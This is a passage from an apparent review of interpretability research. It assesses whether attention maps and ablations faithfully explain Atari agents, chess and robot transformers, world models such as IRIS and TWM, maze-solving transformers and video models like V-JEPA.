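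Gaze also doesn't show everything a player keeps track of. When Guo and colleagues trained agents to value distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones, the Breakout map highlighted the number of lives left. People rarely look at that number, but they may well remember it.

Nikulin and colleagues used the same recordings to score maps from built-in attention. Their module multiplies each cell of the network's grid by a positive number, and these numbers don't have to sum to 1. One of their measures, shuffled AUC, tests whether the map is brighter where people looked in this frame than where they looked in other frames. A map that is always brightest in the middle scores about 0.5, the chance level. The table compares their standard attention network with whichever of the five networks matched people best.

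| Game | Standard network: game score | Standard network: match | Best-matching network: game score | Best-matching network: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 624 | 0.530 | 601 | 0.758 |
| Enduro | 5,094 | 0.530 | 2,114 | 0.579 |
| Ms. Pacman | 5,421 | 0.520 | 3,943 | 0.629 |
| Seaquest | 2,440 | 0.453 | 1,368 | 0.693 |
| Space Invaders | 9,359 | 0.656 | 2,096 | 0.679 |

The standard network had the highest average score of the five in every game, though scores varied a lot between runs. It also matched people least in Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Seaquest. Its match in Seaquest was 0.453, below the chance level of 0.5, although Nikulin and colleagues write that all their models beat chance. The ranking also depends on the measure used. On a measure that doesn't correct for places where people always look, the standard network matched people best in Enduro.

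These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that better players have more human-like maps. Guo and colleagues found that pattern as a single design learned and across different algorithms, but it apparently doesn't hold across attention modules.

Training agents to attend where humans look doesn't settle the question either. *GazeAct* (2026) trained robots with an extra penalty for attention that strayed from human gaze. Over four tasks, the success rate averaged 64% without the penalty, 77% with a very light one, and 38% with the heaviest. Human gaze seems to be a useful hint during training, but the robots trained with the heaviest penalty performed worst, even though their maps were presumably the most human-like. *ActGaze* (2026) instead uses interventions to find regions that change a robot's actions when altered, and trains the robot to direct its gaze there.

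### The right objects for another reason

Pong is the clearest example of an agent whose heatmap looks as a person would expect even though its strategy differs from a person's. Heatmaps of trained agents highlight the ball and both paddles. *HackAtari* (2024) warns that this misleads observers into thinking the agent has understood the game. The computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so the paddle's position shows roughly how high the ball is. An agent can therefore return nearly every shot by following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

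*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that overwrites the game's memory so that the opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent. The ball looks and moves as before, and the game is no harder, but agents that relied on the opponent's paddle now miss. The heatmap correctly marked the paddle as important but did not show that the agent was using it to locate the ball.

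Blüml and colleagues extended the approach to 15 games, changing each in a way that should make it no harder for people, such as stopping the cars in a road-crossing game. People scored higher in 13 of them, though practice probably helped because they always played the altered version last. IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based agents, lost more than half its performance in 10. A lower score shows only that an agent is brittle. Finding the cue it relied on takes a targeted change like the one in Pong.

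An agent can also succeed when its heatmap looks wrong to a human. The driving agent trained on a noisy background marked only noise, where no human driver would look, and still got around the track.

### Interventions on agents with transformer attention

Attention patterns in Leela, a chess program that uses a transformer, have led to testable claims. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) identified 22 attention heads, out of 360, whose weights follow a knight's legal moves, along with 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks.

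They tested whether the network looks ahead instead of treating these patterns as an explanation. In puzzles with one best line of play, they set to zero the attention weights that carry information out of the square where the third move lands. They also replaced the output of one head at a time and measured how far the odds of the correct move fell. One head, L12H12, appeared to pass information from the squares of later moves back to those of earlier ones. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) disabled heads in further tests and again found that L12H12 plays a crucial role. The claim specifies a head, a pair of squares and a direction of information flow, so the experiments could have refuted it.

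Even a mechanism that passes such tests may not determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analyses on puzzles whose solution the network "forgets" and argues that learned habits can override look-ahead.

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested two robot models, π0.5 and OpenVLA, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. On a set of long simulated tasks called LIBERO-10, the brightest patch in OpenVLA's heatmap fell on the robot or a relevant object 96% of the time, compared with 63% for π0.5. The researchers then blocked direct attention from the action tokens to the image or the text. The table gives success rates for LIBERO-10 and for a set of tasks about spatial relations.

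| Attention blocked | π0.5, LIBERO-10 (%) | π0.5, spatial (%) | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 (%) | OpenVLA, spatial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 98.5 | 58.0 | 75.5 |
| From actions to image | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 44.0 |
| From actions to text | 39.0 | 99.0 | 0 | 0 |

On the spatial tasks, OpenVLA kept more than half its success without any direct attention from its actions to the image. Its text tokens come after the image and can collect visual information, which the actions can then get from the text. A heatmap of attention from actions to image does not show this indirect route.

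Hiding the target object lowered average success by 76 points for π0.5 and 48 for OpenVLA, so both depend on the objects their maps highlight. Attention that shifts with the steps of a task is weak evidence that the robot is following the instruction. When the task is to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it, attention moves from the stove to the pot at about the right time, but a routine learned for that scene would produce much the same map. When Shi and colleagues changed the object named in an instruction, the robot often continued with the original task. Some edits had little effect on success, while replacing "moka pot" with "frypan" cut it from 75% to 30%.

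## Attention in transformer world models of Atari games

Some game-playing agents do most of their training inside a transformer world model, which predicts the next frame of a game from earlier frames and actions. Researchers have drawn attention maps for these models and used the maps to argue that a model remembers past rewards or tracks objects.

### From game frames to predicted tokens

*Transformers Are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) introduced an agent of this kind called IRIS. It begins with an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses a picture and a decoder that reconstructs it. The encoder turns each 64 by 64 pixel frame into 16 vectors in a 4 by 4 grid. IRIS then replaces each vector with the closest of 512 learned vectors in a codebook and uses the number of that codebook entry as the token.

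A token for the player's action follows the 16 frame tokens, and then come the tokens of the next frame. The transformer processes up to 20 such steps, or 20 × 17 = 340 tokens, in 10 layers of four heads each. It predicts the next frame one token at a time:

$$\hat z_{t+1}^{k}\sim p\left(\hat z_{t+1}^{k}\mid z_{\le t},\,a_{\le t},\,z_{t+1}^{<k}\right)$$

Here z stands for frame tokens and a for actions, t is the time step, and k is the token's position within the frame. The last term means that each new token also depends on the tokens already predicted for the same frame. The transformer also predicts the reward and whether the game ends.

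The policy learns by playing inside this model. At each of 20 steps, it chooses an action, the transformer predicts the next 16 tokens, and the decoder turns them into a picture for the policy to act on. IRIS alternates this imagined play with real play, which supplies new data for the world model. After 100,000 real actions per game, or about two hours of play, IRIS beat the human reference score in 10 of 26 Atari games.

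The policy is a separate network that receives only reconstructed frames, and it doesn't need the transformer to play the real game. The transformer's attention maps can therefore help explain an imagined frame, but they don't directly explain the policy's moves.

### How the maps differ from a classifier's

A heatmap of an image classifier usually shows one row of attention weights, the class token's. In IRIS, every predicted token has its own row in each of the 40 heads, which gives 640 maps for a single new frame. Each map can cover 20 frames, the actions between them, and the tokens already generated for the new frame. If the transformer has just placed the ball in one cell, the prediction for the next cell may attend to that token, perhaps to avoid drawing a second ball. The bright spot on the map then marks a token the model has just generated rather than part of the game's past.

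The output being explained is a probability for each of the 512 codebook entries. Unlike a move, this prediction has a correct answer, the real next frame. But swapping one codebook entry for a similar one may hardly change the picture, so a change in the predicted token does not reliably show how much the predicted frame has changed.

Information from an earlier frame can reach a predicted token only through attention, so in that sense the transformer has an attention bottleneck. But the information can move in any of ten layers and pass through intermediate tokens, so an attention weight of zero in one layer doesn't rule out that the prediction depends on the earlier frame.

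Brunner and colleagues' formula also applies to IRIS, where each value vector has 256 / 4 = 64 entries. With all 340 tokens in view, a head's weights can change in at least 340 − 64 − 1 = 275 independent directions without changing its output. With only one frame and one action, or 17 tokens, the formula doesn't guarantee any such directions. The output therefore constrains the attention map less as the history in view gets longer.

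The link between a token and its part of the screen is also loose. The encoder has its own self-attention layers, so a token in one corner can hold information about the whole frame. The encoder can also drop an object entirely, and an attention map cannot highlight an object that is missing from the tokens. In the game Alien, Micheli and colleagues found that reconstructions from 16 tokens per frame often omitted the player, whereas reconstructions from 64 tokens preserved it.

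### Past rewards in Assault

*Transformer-based World Models Are Happy With 100k Interactions* (Robine, Höftmann and colleagues, 2023) includes attention maps for a similar model, TWM. TWM compresses a stack of four frames into a single state token and also gives the transformer a token for each reward. With a history of 16 steps and no reward yet for the last one, the input has 47 tokens.

| | Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | IRIS | TWM |
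|---|---|---|---|
| What one token stands for | A patch of the image | A sixteenth of a frame, or an action | Four whole frames, an action or a reward |
| Tokens a map can cover | 196 | 340 | 47 |
| Output to explain | A label | One token of the next frame | The next state, the reward and whether play continues |

TWM's maps therefore show which steps and which kinds of token get attention, but not which part of the screen. Robine and colleagues computed the maps with attention rollout, which they adapted to a transformer whose tokens can attend only to earlier ones.

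Robine and colleagues' main example is an imagined sequence from Assault, a shooting game. Much of the attention goes to the current action and the last three states. Some goes to older states and rewards, but hardly any to older actions. Two large rewards stand out, which they say "confirms that the rewards in the input sequence are used". They suggest that the rewards mark events in the game that help with prediction.

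The map alone can't confirm this, for the same reasons that apply to rollout in image classifiers. The closest test in the paper compares the agents with ones whose models were retrained without reward tokens. Across three games, scores fell considerably in some and stayed about the same in others. Robine and colleagues suggest that where scores held, states and actions are enough for a correct prediction. They also shortened the history from 16 steps to 4, which lowered scores.

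Since these are separately trained models, the comparisons don't show that the original model used those two rewards in that sequence. One could test this by setting the two rewards to zero, leaving the other tokens alone, and measuring how much the predicted state changes. Doing the same to two rewards that received little attention would provide a control.

A second map comes from Freeway, in which the player crosses a busy road. When a car hits the player and pushes it back, the transformer attends more than usual to past states and rewards. Robine and colleagues conclude that the model has learned to handle collisions separately. The past states could well help, since they show that a collision is under way. The attention to rewards is harder to explain, because Freeway gives a reward only for crossing the whole road, so most of those reward tokens must be zeros. They may act as attention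 sinks, like the background patches in LLaVA, but nobody has tested this.

### Heads in a multi-agent model

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Transformers with Centralized Aggregation are Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent World Models*, extended IRIS to teams of agents in the strategy game StarCraft II. Their model, MARIE, uses a transformer to predict what each agent will observe next. A separate attention module, the Perceiver, combines information from all the agents at each step. Like IRIS, MARIE compresses each observation into 16 tokens, although its observations are lists of numbers rather than pictures.

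In the published maps, a head in the transformer's sixth layer attends mostly to the previous step, while a head in the ninth layer attends to the same token position in several earlier steps, which produces regular stripes. The maps also show one Perceiver head in which each agent attends to different tokens and another in which all the agents attend to nearly the same ones.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the first pattern as a sign that the model has learned the Markov property, meaning that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The evidence for this is weak, because each agent observes only part of the battlefield, so its latest observation generally isn't enough to predict the next one. The striped head also attends to older steps. Replacing everything before the last step and checking whether the prediction changes would test the interpretation directly.

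They also suggest that the variety of patterns may be the key to accurate predictions. They did not alter any head, but they trained a version without the Perceiver. This version won about as often as the full model with three agents, and clearly less often with more agents. The result supports the claim that sharing information between agents matters, but not the claim that either attention pattern matters.

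### A beacon the agent has to remember

Attention to the past is easier to interpret when the task determines what an agent must remember, as in *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Esslinger, Platt and Amato, 2022). The paper's agent, DTQN, uses a transformer to estimate the future reward of every possible action from its last 50 observations. Each observation is one token, and the agent has no world model.

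In one task, the agent moves through a small grid and can see only the six cells in front of it. It has to find a coloured beacon and then go to the flag of the same colour. The colours change between episodes, so an agent that forgets the beacon can only guess between two flags. An agent without memory never succeeded more than 50% of the time, whereas DTQN reached about 75% on the larger grid.

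In the published map, all later observations attend strongly to the one that contains the green beacon. On a smaller grid, the agent at one point sees only the green flag but needs the blue one. It attends to the blue beacon and to its first observation, which showed both flags, and then backs towards the blue flag.

The task and the success rate, rather than the attention map, give us good reason to believe that the agent depends on the highlighted observation. The map shows a plausible route for the information but doesn't establish it, because DTQN has two layers, and later tokens can pick up the beacon's colour in the first layer and pass it on in the second. The drawings also omit all weights below 0.2. Esslinger and colleagues acknowledge the debate over attention as explanation and did not intervene on the weights. A simple test would change the beacon's colour in the stored observations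 just before the agent chooses a flag. If the agent then went to the other flag, its choice must depend on those observations.

In Pong and Breakout, it is fairly clear what a model has to remember about the ball, which is unusual for Atari games. A single frame shows the ball's position but not its direction, so IRIS must get the direction from an earlier frame, while TWM can get it from the four frames in one state token.

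### Forty heads in IRIS

Zhang (2026), who was not part of the MARIE team, examined IRIS itself in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, using models of Breakout and Pong. Zhang used entropy to measure how widely each of the 40 heads spreads its attention. The values range from 1.0 to 1.75, equivalent to an even spread over about three to six tokens. Zhang compares them with a maximum of 2.83, the logarithm of 17, so the study seems to have used one frame and one action at a time instead of a 20-step sequence.

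The comparison may exaggerate how selective the heads are. A token in IRIS can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token has one option and only the last has all 17. If attention were as even as possible at every position, the entropy would average 1.97, not 2.83. Zhang doesn't say which positions the averages include. If they include every position, some heads spread their attention almost evenly.

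Low entropy would be weak evidence anyway, given Mann and colleagues' results for vision-language models, but researchers still report it. *World Tokens* (2026) describes a robot policy that learns to predict video as well as actions. In one episode, the policy's most-attended patch received 0.42 of the attention, compared with 0.10 for a version trained without video prediction.

Zhang also averaged each head's attention to the 16 frame tokens and drew the result as a 4 by 4 map. The four most selective heads attend most to different regions, which Zhang takes as a sign that different heads track different elements of the game. But an average map can't show that a head tracks the ball, because it doesn't show whether the head's attention moves when the ball moves. The score and the bricks stay in the same cells, so a head that always attends to those cells will seem to track them.

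The order of the tokens creates another bias. If attention were spread evenly over 17 positions, the first frame token would get an average weight of about 0.20 and the last about 0.007, because more positions can attend to the first. This could make the top-left corner look important in every head, but it can't explain why different heads prefer different regions.

### Probes and shifted states

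Zhang next used linear probes, which predict a quantity such as the ball's position from a weighted sum of the entries in a layer's hidden state. The correct values for 10,000 frames per game came from the Atari's memory. The table gives R² for Breakout. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and negative values mean worse than that.

| What the probe uses | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
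|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, linear | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, small neural network | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The results for the paddle and the score reveal little about IRIS, since the raw pixels do equally well. The pixels do worse only on the ball, and the pixel probe may have failed there for a technical reason. A colour frame has 12,288 values, more than the number of frames, so a linear probe on all these values can easily fit accidental patterns.

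The transformer also adds almost nothing to what the probes find. The R² for the ball's horizontal position is 0.83 from the encoder's output and 0.85 from the best transformer layer. Zhang suggests that the encoder handles space while the transformer handles change over time. This is reasonable, but the probes can't confirm it because they test positions in single frames and, as Zhang acknowledges, may miss what the model carries from frame to frame. The ball's direction would be a good quantity to probe in longer sequences.

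Since a probe can't show how the model uses what it finds, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) also notes, Zhang shifted the hidden states in layer 5 along the direction each probe had found:

$$h'=h+\alpha\hat w$$

Here ŵ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and α is the size of the shift. Zhang used KL divergence to measure how much the predicted token probabilities changed. Larger shifts caused larger changes, with a correlation of about 0.97 for the ball's two coordinates and the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses these directions.

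A random direction could also produce a correlation this high. When a prediction changes smoothly, the KL divergence at first grows with the square of the shift, whatever the direction. Evenly spaced numbers from zero upwards have a correlation of about 0.97 with their squares. Zhang reports no test with random directions.

The size of the effects is more informative. At α = 40, shifting along the paddle's direction changed the prediction by a KL divergence of 0.033, about 16 times the 0.002 for the ball. But without random directions for comparison, we can't tell whether 0.002 is more than a random shift of the same size would cause. Decoding the predicted frame would also show whether the shift moves the ball sideways, as it should if the model uses the direction for the ball's horizontal position. The KL divergence doesn't show this.

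### Replacing one token at a time

The strongest evidence in the study comes from ablation. Zhang replaced each of the 16 frame tokens in turn with zeros, an average vector or a random codebook entry, and measured how much the prediction changed. The order of the tokens was almost the same for all three replacements, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between zeros and averages and above 0.99 between zeros and random entries. In the deletion tests on semiconductor wafers, however, changing the replacement reversed the ranking.

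In Breakout, the top-left token, which covers part of the score and the bricks, mattered most. Replacing it shifted the prediction by a KL divergence of more than 1.0 and changed about half of the predicted tokens.

Zhang takes this as evidence that tokens containing game objects are especially important. But the top-left token is also the first in the sequence. It may be an attention sink, like the marker that begins every text in LLaVA, in which case removing it could disrupt the model regardless of its content. The first token can also influence every later position, while the last frame token can influence very few. All three replacements have this problem, so their agreement doesn't rule out an effect of position. Repeating the test on a frame in the middle of a long sequence would help, because its top-left token would no longer come first.

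The ball's role is also unclear. Zhang reports that the damage from replacing a token correlates with the token's distance from the ball, at about 0.56 in Breakout and 0.13 in Pong. Taken literally, a positive correlation means that replacing tokens farther from the ball does more damage. This would fit the importance of the top-left corner, but would be odd if the model's main task were to follow the ball.

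### Comparing attention with damage

Zhang measures how much attention the tokens get and how much damage removing them causes, but does not report whether the two agree. The paper covers two simple games in a few pages, and no follow-up seems to have made the comparison yet. The closest precedent is Sadanandan and Behzadan's test on chest X-rays.

The experiment would take little compute because IRIS is small. One would take full 20-step sequences from real games and record each head's attention from the position that predicts a new token. Each earlier token would then be replaced, one at a time, with the token from the same cell of another frame, which keeps the input realistic. One would measure how much each replacement changes the prediction and compute the rank correlation between these changes and the attention weights. With 16 tokens, chance alone typically produces correlations of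 about 0.26 in either direction, so a few example frames would not be enough.

A high correlation could still arise because some cells, such as one in a corner, always get attention and always matter. To rule this out, one could follow a single cell over many frames and check whether replacing its token does more damage when the cell gets more attention. Both attention and damage should rise when the ball enters the cell and fall when it leaves.

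Replacing a token removes it for every head and every layer. To test a single weight on the map, one would leave the token in place and block only the attention from the predicting position to it. If replacing the token changed the prediction a great deal but blocking this attention barely changed it, the information must have reached the prediction by another route.

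## From attention pattern to tested mechanism in maze and video models

A transformer that solves mazes is easier to test than IRIS because its correct output is a definite path. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) started from an attention pattern in such a transformer, then altered the model's internal record of the maze and checked whether its path changed to match. They use "world model" to mean this internal record, not a separate simulator.

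### Writing a maze as tokens

The mazes fit on a grid of up to 7 by 7 cells and contain no loops, so only one path connects any two cells. The input lists the maze's connections in random order. Each connection takes four tokens: a cell, a two-way arrow, a neighbouring cell and a semicolon. The start and target cells follow the list, and the transformer then writes the path one cell at a time.

Spies and colleagues trained many transformers and closely examined two, nicknamed Stan and Terry. Both have six layers and about 19 million parameters. Stan has eight heads per layer, adds a learned vector for each position in the sequence, and solves 96.6% of mazes. Terry has four heads per layer, marks positions by rotating its queries and keys, and solves 94.3%.

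### Heads that collect a connection

At each semicolon, three of Stan's first-layer heads and all four of Terry's attend mostly to the token one or three places back, which is one of the two cells in the connection that has just ended. Stan's heads also divide the cells like the two colors of a chessboard. Head 3 tends to attend to cells whose coordinates add up to an even number, and head 7 to those with an odd sum. Head 5 often splits its attention between both cells and sometimes attends to the odd cell in place of head 7. For the connection between (4,4) and (4,5), head 3 therefore tends to attend to (4,4) and head 7 to (4,5).

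| | (4,4) | Arrow | (4,5) | Semicolon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places back from the semicolon | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of coordinates | 8, even | – | 9, odd | – |
| Head that attends to it most | Head 3 | – | Head 7 | – |

Neighbouring maze cells alternate between even and odd, like the colours on a chessboard, so every connection joins an even cell to an odd one. Heads 3 and 7 can therefore collect both cells, whichever one the input lists first.

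In long inputs, the pattern changes after token 100, when Stan's heads attend five and seven places back, to the cells of the previous connection. An explanation based only on the start of the map would be wrong for these later tokens.

These maps suggested that the first layer stores each connection at a semicolon for later layers to use. They are better evidence than most attention maps about where information comes from, because tokens haven't exchanged any information before the first layer. At that point, the token for (4,4) contains only that cell and its position in the sequence.

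To find what the heads add at the semicolon, which the maps don't show, Spies and colleagues multiplied each cell's starting vector by a head's value and mixing matrices. In Stan, the resulting vectors are longer for even cells in head 3 and mostly longer for odd cells in heads 5 and 7. These heads therefore attend most to the cells from which they add the most, unlike the BERT heads that put large weights on separators with very short vectors. Terry's heads don't divide the cells as neatly.

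### Finding the stored connections

Spies and colleagues next searched for the connections in the hidden states after the first layer, using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts each hidden state of 512 numbers into 2,048 numbers, called features, and back. Its training keeps most features at zero, and on average only about 21 are active at once in Terry and 28 in Stan. Ideally, each feature represents one thing. Replacing the hidden states with the autoencoder's reconstructions did not change the models' behaviour, so the reconstructions lost little of importance.

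To find the feature for a connection, the researchers first compared mazes with and without it. This often failed because adding a connection can also change the solution, which changes many other features. They then trained decision trees to predict from the features at a semicolon whether it followed a particular connection. In Terry, one feature was enough for each connection. Stan needed two, one specific to the connection and one shared across all connections. Terry stores connections more cleanly than Stan even though its attention maps are messier, which suggests that a tidy attention map is a poor guide to how cleanly a model stores information.

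The features came from a method that doesn't use attention maps, so the researchers could check whether the two lines of evidence were consistent. For Stan, the vectors that the heads write closely matched the features, but only after the researchers adjusted for the shared feature, and they chose the size of that adjustment to give the best match.

In a second check that needed fewer assumptions, the researchers replaced one head's output at the semicolon of a given connection with its average over mazes that lack the connection, and measured how much the connection's feature changed. In Stan, the features responded to the heads that the maps had suggested, with the same chessboard division. Terry's features also responded, but without a clear pattern.

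### Changing the maze inside the model

In the final step, Spies and colleagues switched features on or off and let the model write its path. In one maze, they switched on Terry's feature for a connection between (1,2) and (1,3) that didn't exist, and Terry took a path that would be correct if it did. This test is more specific than shifting the hidden states in IRIS, which measured only how much the prediction changed, because they could use the hypothesis to predict which new path the model should take.

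The researchers repeated the test on 200 mazes for each connection. Adding connections worked better than removing them, and they suggest that the models rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. But adding was also the stronger test, because it switched on the connection's feature at every semicolon, and a 5 by 5 maze has 24 of them. Removing a connection changes its feature at essentially one semicolon, because the feature is almost always zero at the others. The removed connection's cells also stay in the input, so later layers might still collect them.

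For Stan, additions worked in 35% of cases and removals never did. The removal test starts from a maze with an extra connection in the input, and Stan can't solve mazes with more connections than its training mazes had. Given that limit, the success of any additions is surprising. Stan can apparently make some use of an extra connection added as a feature, even though it can't use one added to the input as four more tokens.

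The researchers used the attention maps to choose which heads and tokens to examine. The maps could not show what the heads wrote or whether later layers used it, so the researchers also needed the matrices, the features and the interventions. The experiments connect heads to features and features to paths, but Spies and colleagues don't report the direct test of changing a head's attention and recording the resulting path.

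### Heads that follow a hand

Attention maps from a video model suggest a similar mechanism, but there is less evidence for it. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a transformer on 868 hours of video, mostly from cameras worn on young children's heads. The model receives one complete frame and a tenth of the patches from a frame less than half a second later, and fills in the rest of the later frame. The first frame shows what things look like, so the patches from the second mainly supply information about movement.

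To test how well the model predicts simple physics, Aw and colleagues used pairs of photographs in which a hand moves an object on a table. They gave the model the first photograph, a small square of the second showing where the hand was, and some squares from the border to show that the camera had not moved. The model predicted the rest of the second photograph. A prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real second photograph than to the first, and nearly all predictions were correct in almost all categories. Since the hand's square is the main clue to what moved, this is good evidence that the predictions depend on it.

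The researchers also picked a point on the moving object and examined which patches the model attended to when predicting it. Several heads consistently followed the hand, which they call the "causal agent". The hand moves the object in the scene, but the maps don't show whether attention to the hand causes the model to predict that movement. The smaller version of the model has 288 heads, so a few might follow the hand without having much effect on the prediction. The hand's square is also one of the few visible parts of the second frame, so a head that attended to any visible patch would attend to it too.

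An experimenter could block attention from the object to the hand in these heads and check whether the object stays still in the predicted frame. As a control, they could block the same attention in an equal number of heads that don't follow the hand. They would need to block all the hand-following heads together, since any one left unblocked might compensate for the others.

### Why removing one head can show little

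Researchers can remove a head in several ways. Zero ablation sets its output to zero, and mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many inputs. Patching replaces it with the head's output on a different input or, as in the maze study, with its average output over inputs that lack a particular thing.

Zero ablation can make a head look more important than it is when the head adds nearly the same vector every time. Suppose one entry of its output always lies between 4.9 and 5.1. Setting that entry to zero gives later layers a value that never occurred in training, so the model may fail even if the head carried little information. Replacing the entry with 5 instead removes only the part that varies with the input.

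Other heads can make an attention head look less important than it is. If two heads supply the same information, removing either one changes little, so a researcher who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither matters. Kadem and Zheng point out that the usual tests of faithfulness assume that removing a component has the same effect whatever else is present, and this assumption often fails in transformers.

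Later parts of the network can also adjust when a head is removed. Their input changes, so later heads may attend to different tokens and get the information from those instead. Layer normalisation rescales what is left, so if the removal shortens a token's vector, the remaining contributions become larger. A small drop in performance therefore shows that the model can work without the head, but not that the head contributed nothing in the intact model.

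### Local heads in video transformers

Yang, Liu and Nie (2026), in *Beyond Head Importance*, removed many heads at once from four video transformers, each with 384 heads. In each of 3,000 trials, they chose a quarter of the heads at random and replaced their outputs with averages. They then trained a new linear classifier on the damaged network's output to recognise ten kinds of action. They defined a head's importance as the average loss of accuracy over the trials that removed it.

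This finds some, but not all, of the heads that single-head tests miss. Suppose any one head in a group can supply the direction of movement, so accuracy falls by 40 points only when the whole group is removed. The table shows the results the tests would give if no heads outside the group mattered.

| Heads in the group | Loss when one is removed | Average loss in random trials that remove it | Loss when all are removed |
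|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 0 | 9.9 | 40 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.6 | 40 |

With two heads, a trial that removes one also removes the other about a quarter of the time. With four, a trial that removes one also removes the other three only about 1.5% of the time, so each head looks almost useless again.

Yang and colleagues found something like this among local heads, which attend mostly to nearby patches. They measured a head's range as the average distance from a token to the tokens it attends to, weighted by attention. A head that puts 80% of its attention one patch away and 20% ten patches away has a range of 2.8 patches.

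The next table gives the results for V-JEPA, a model that learns by predicting the features of hidden parts of a video. In the last column, instead of removing the heads, the researchers gave them a fixed attention pattern. The pattern depends only on the distance and direction between two tokens in space and time, so it is the same for every video.

| Quarter of heads removed | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share of loss recovered with fixed patterns (%) |
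|---|---|---|
| Highest individual importance | 34.3 | 27 |
| Most local in space | 43.6 | 56 |

Removing the local heads lowered accuracy more than removing the heads that ranked highest individually, and the two groups overlap only partly. The 9.3-point gap amounts to just 26 of the 280 test videos, but removing local heads also lowered accuracy more in two of the other three models, and by about the same amount in the third. Removing the least important quarter of V-JEPA's heads raised accuracy by 3.9 points.

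The ranges come from attention weights, so attention maps revealed a group of heads whose joint importance ranking heads individually had not shown. However, more than half the loss disappeared when the local heads used the same attention pattern for every video, with value vectors still taken from the current video. A heatmap of a local head may therefore show mostly its usual pattern and little about the particular video.

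Local heads may matter as a group because they can pass information from layer to layer. Yang and colleagues kept either the more local half of V-JEPA's heads or the more long-range half, slightly altered the token at the centre of the video, and measured how strongly tokens at the edge of the picture responded. The response was stronger with the long-range heads in early layers, as expected, but stronger with the local heads in later layers. An attention map of a single layer wouldn't show this connection between the centre and the edge.

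A head's importance also depends on the feed-forward networks. When the researchers switched off the feed-forward network in a layer, the importance ranking of that layer's heads changed substantially. In another test, they kept only the less important half of all heads and retrained just the feed-forward networks. Performance partly recovered, so these networks can learn to make better use of the remaining heads.

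Yang and colleagues train a new classifier after every removal, which can hide some of the damage because the classifier can adapt to whatever information is left. Their scores measure how much information about the action a linear classifier can still extract. A classifier trained on the intact network might score lower after the same removals.

### Hiding nearby tokens

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, also found that short-range attention matters, mainly in V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA. About a third of the way through the network, some unusually local heads appear beside the long-range ones. At the same depth, probes begin to recover the direction a ball is rolling and to distinguish possible videos from impossible ones, such as those where an object vanishes or a cube turns into a cone.

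Joseph and colleagues tested whether short-range attention is responsible by setting the attention weights on nearby tokens to zero in these layers and rescaling the rest. A time step in the table is two video frames. Random guessing would score 50% on the possible and impossible videos, and the ImageNet photographs contain no movement.

| Attention removed | Direction of ball (R²) | Possible or impossible (%) | ImageNet (%) |
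|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Within 3 patches | 0.95 | 67.2 | 33.3 |
| Within 1 time step | 0.94 | 76.4 | 33.3 |
| Both of these | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |

The direction results resemble the invented group of two heads. Removing only the attention that is close in space, or only the attention that is close in time, barely affects the direction information the probe can find, but removing both destroys almost all of it. Testing each kind separately would have suggested that the model needs neither.

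Joseph and colleagues attribute the effect to the local heads, but they removed attention based on token distance from every head in these layers, so long-range heads also lost the some weight they had put on nearby tokens. Testing the local heads themselves would require removing only those heads and comparing the result with removing the same number of long-range heads from the same layers.

Calling the larger cuts "local" also overstates how selective they are. The videos have only eight time steps, so hiding everything within three steps removes, on average, more than two thirds of the tokens. Extending the cut to six steps reduced ImageNet accuracy to 25.6%, so the damage was no longer limited to tasks that involve movement.
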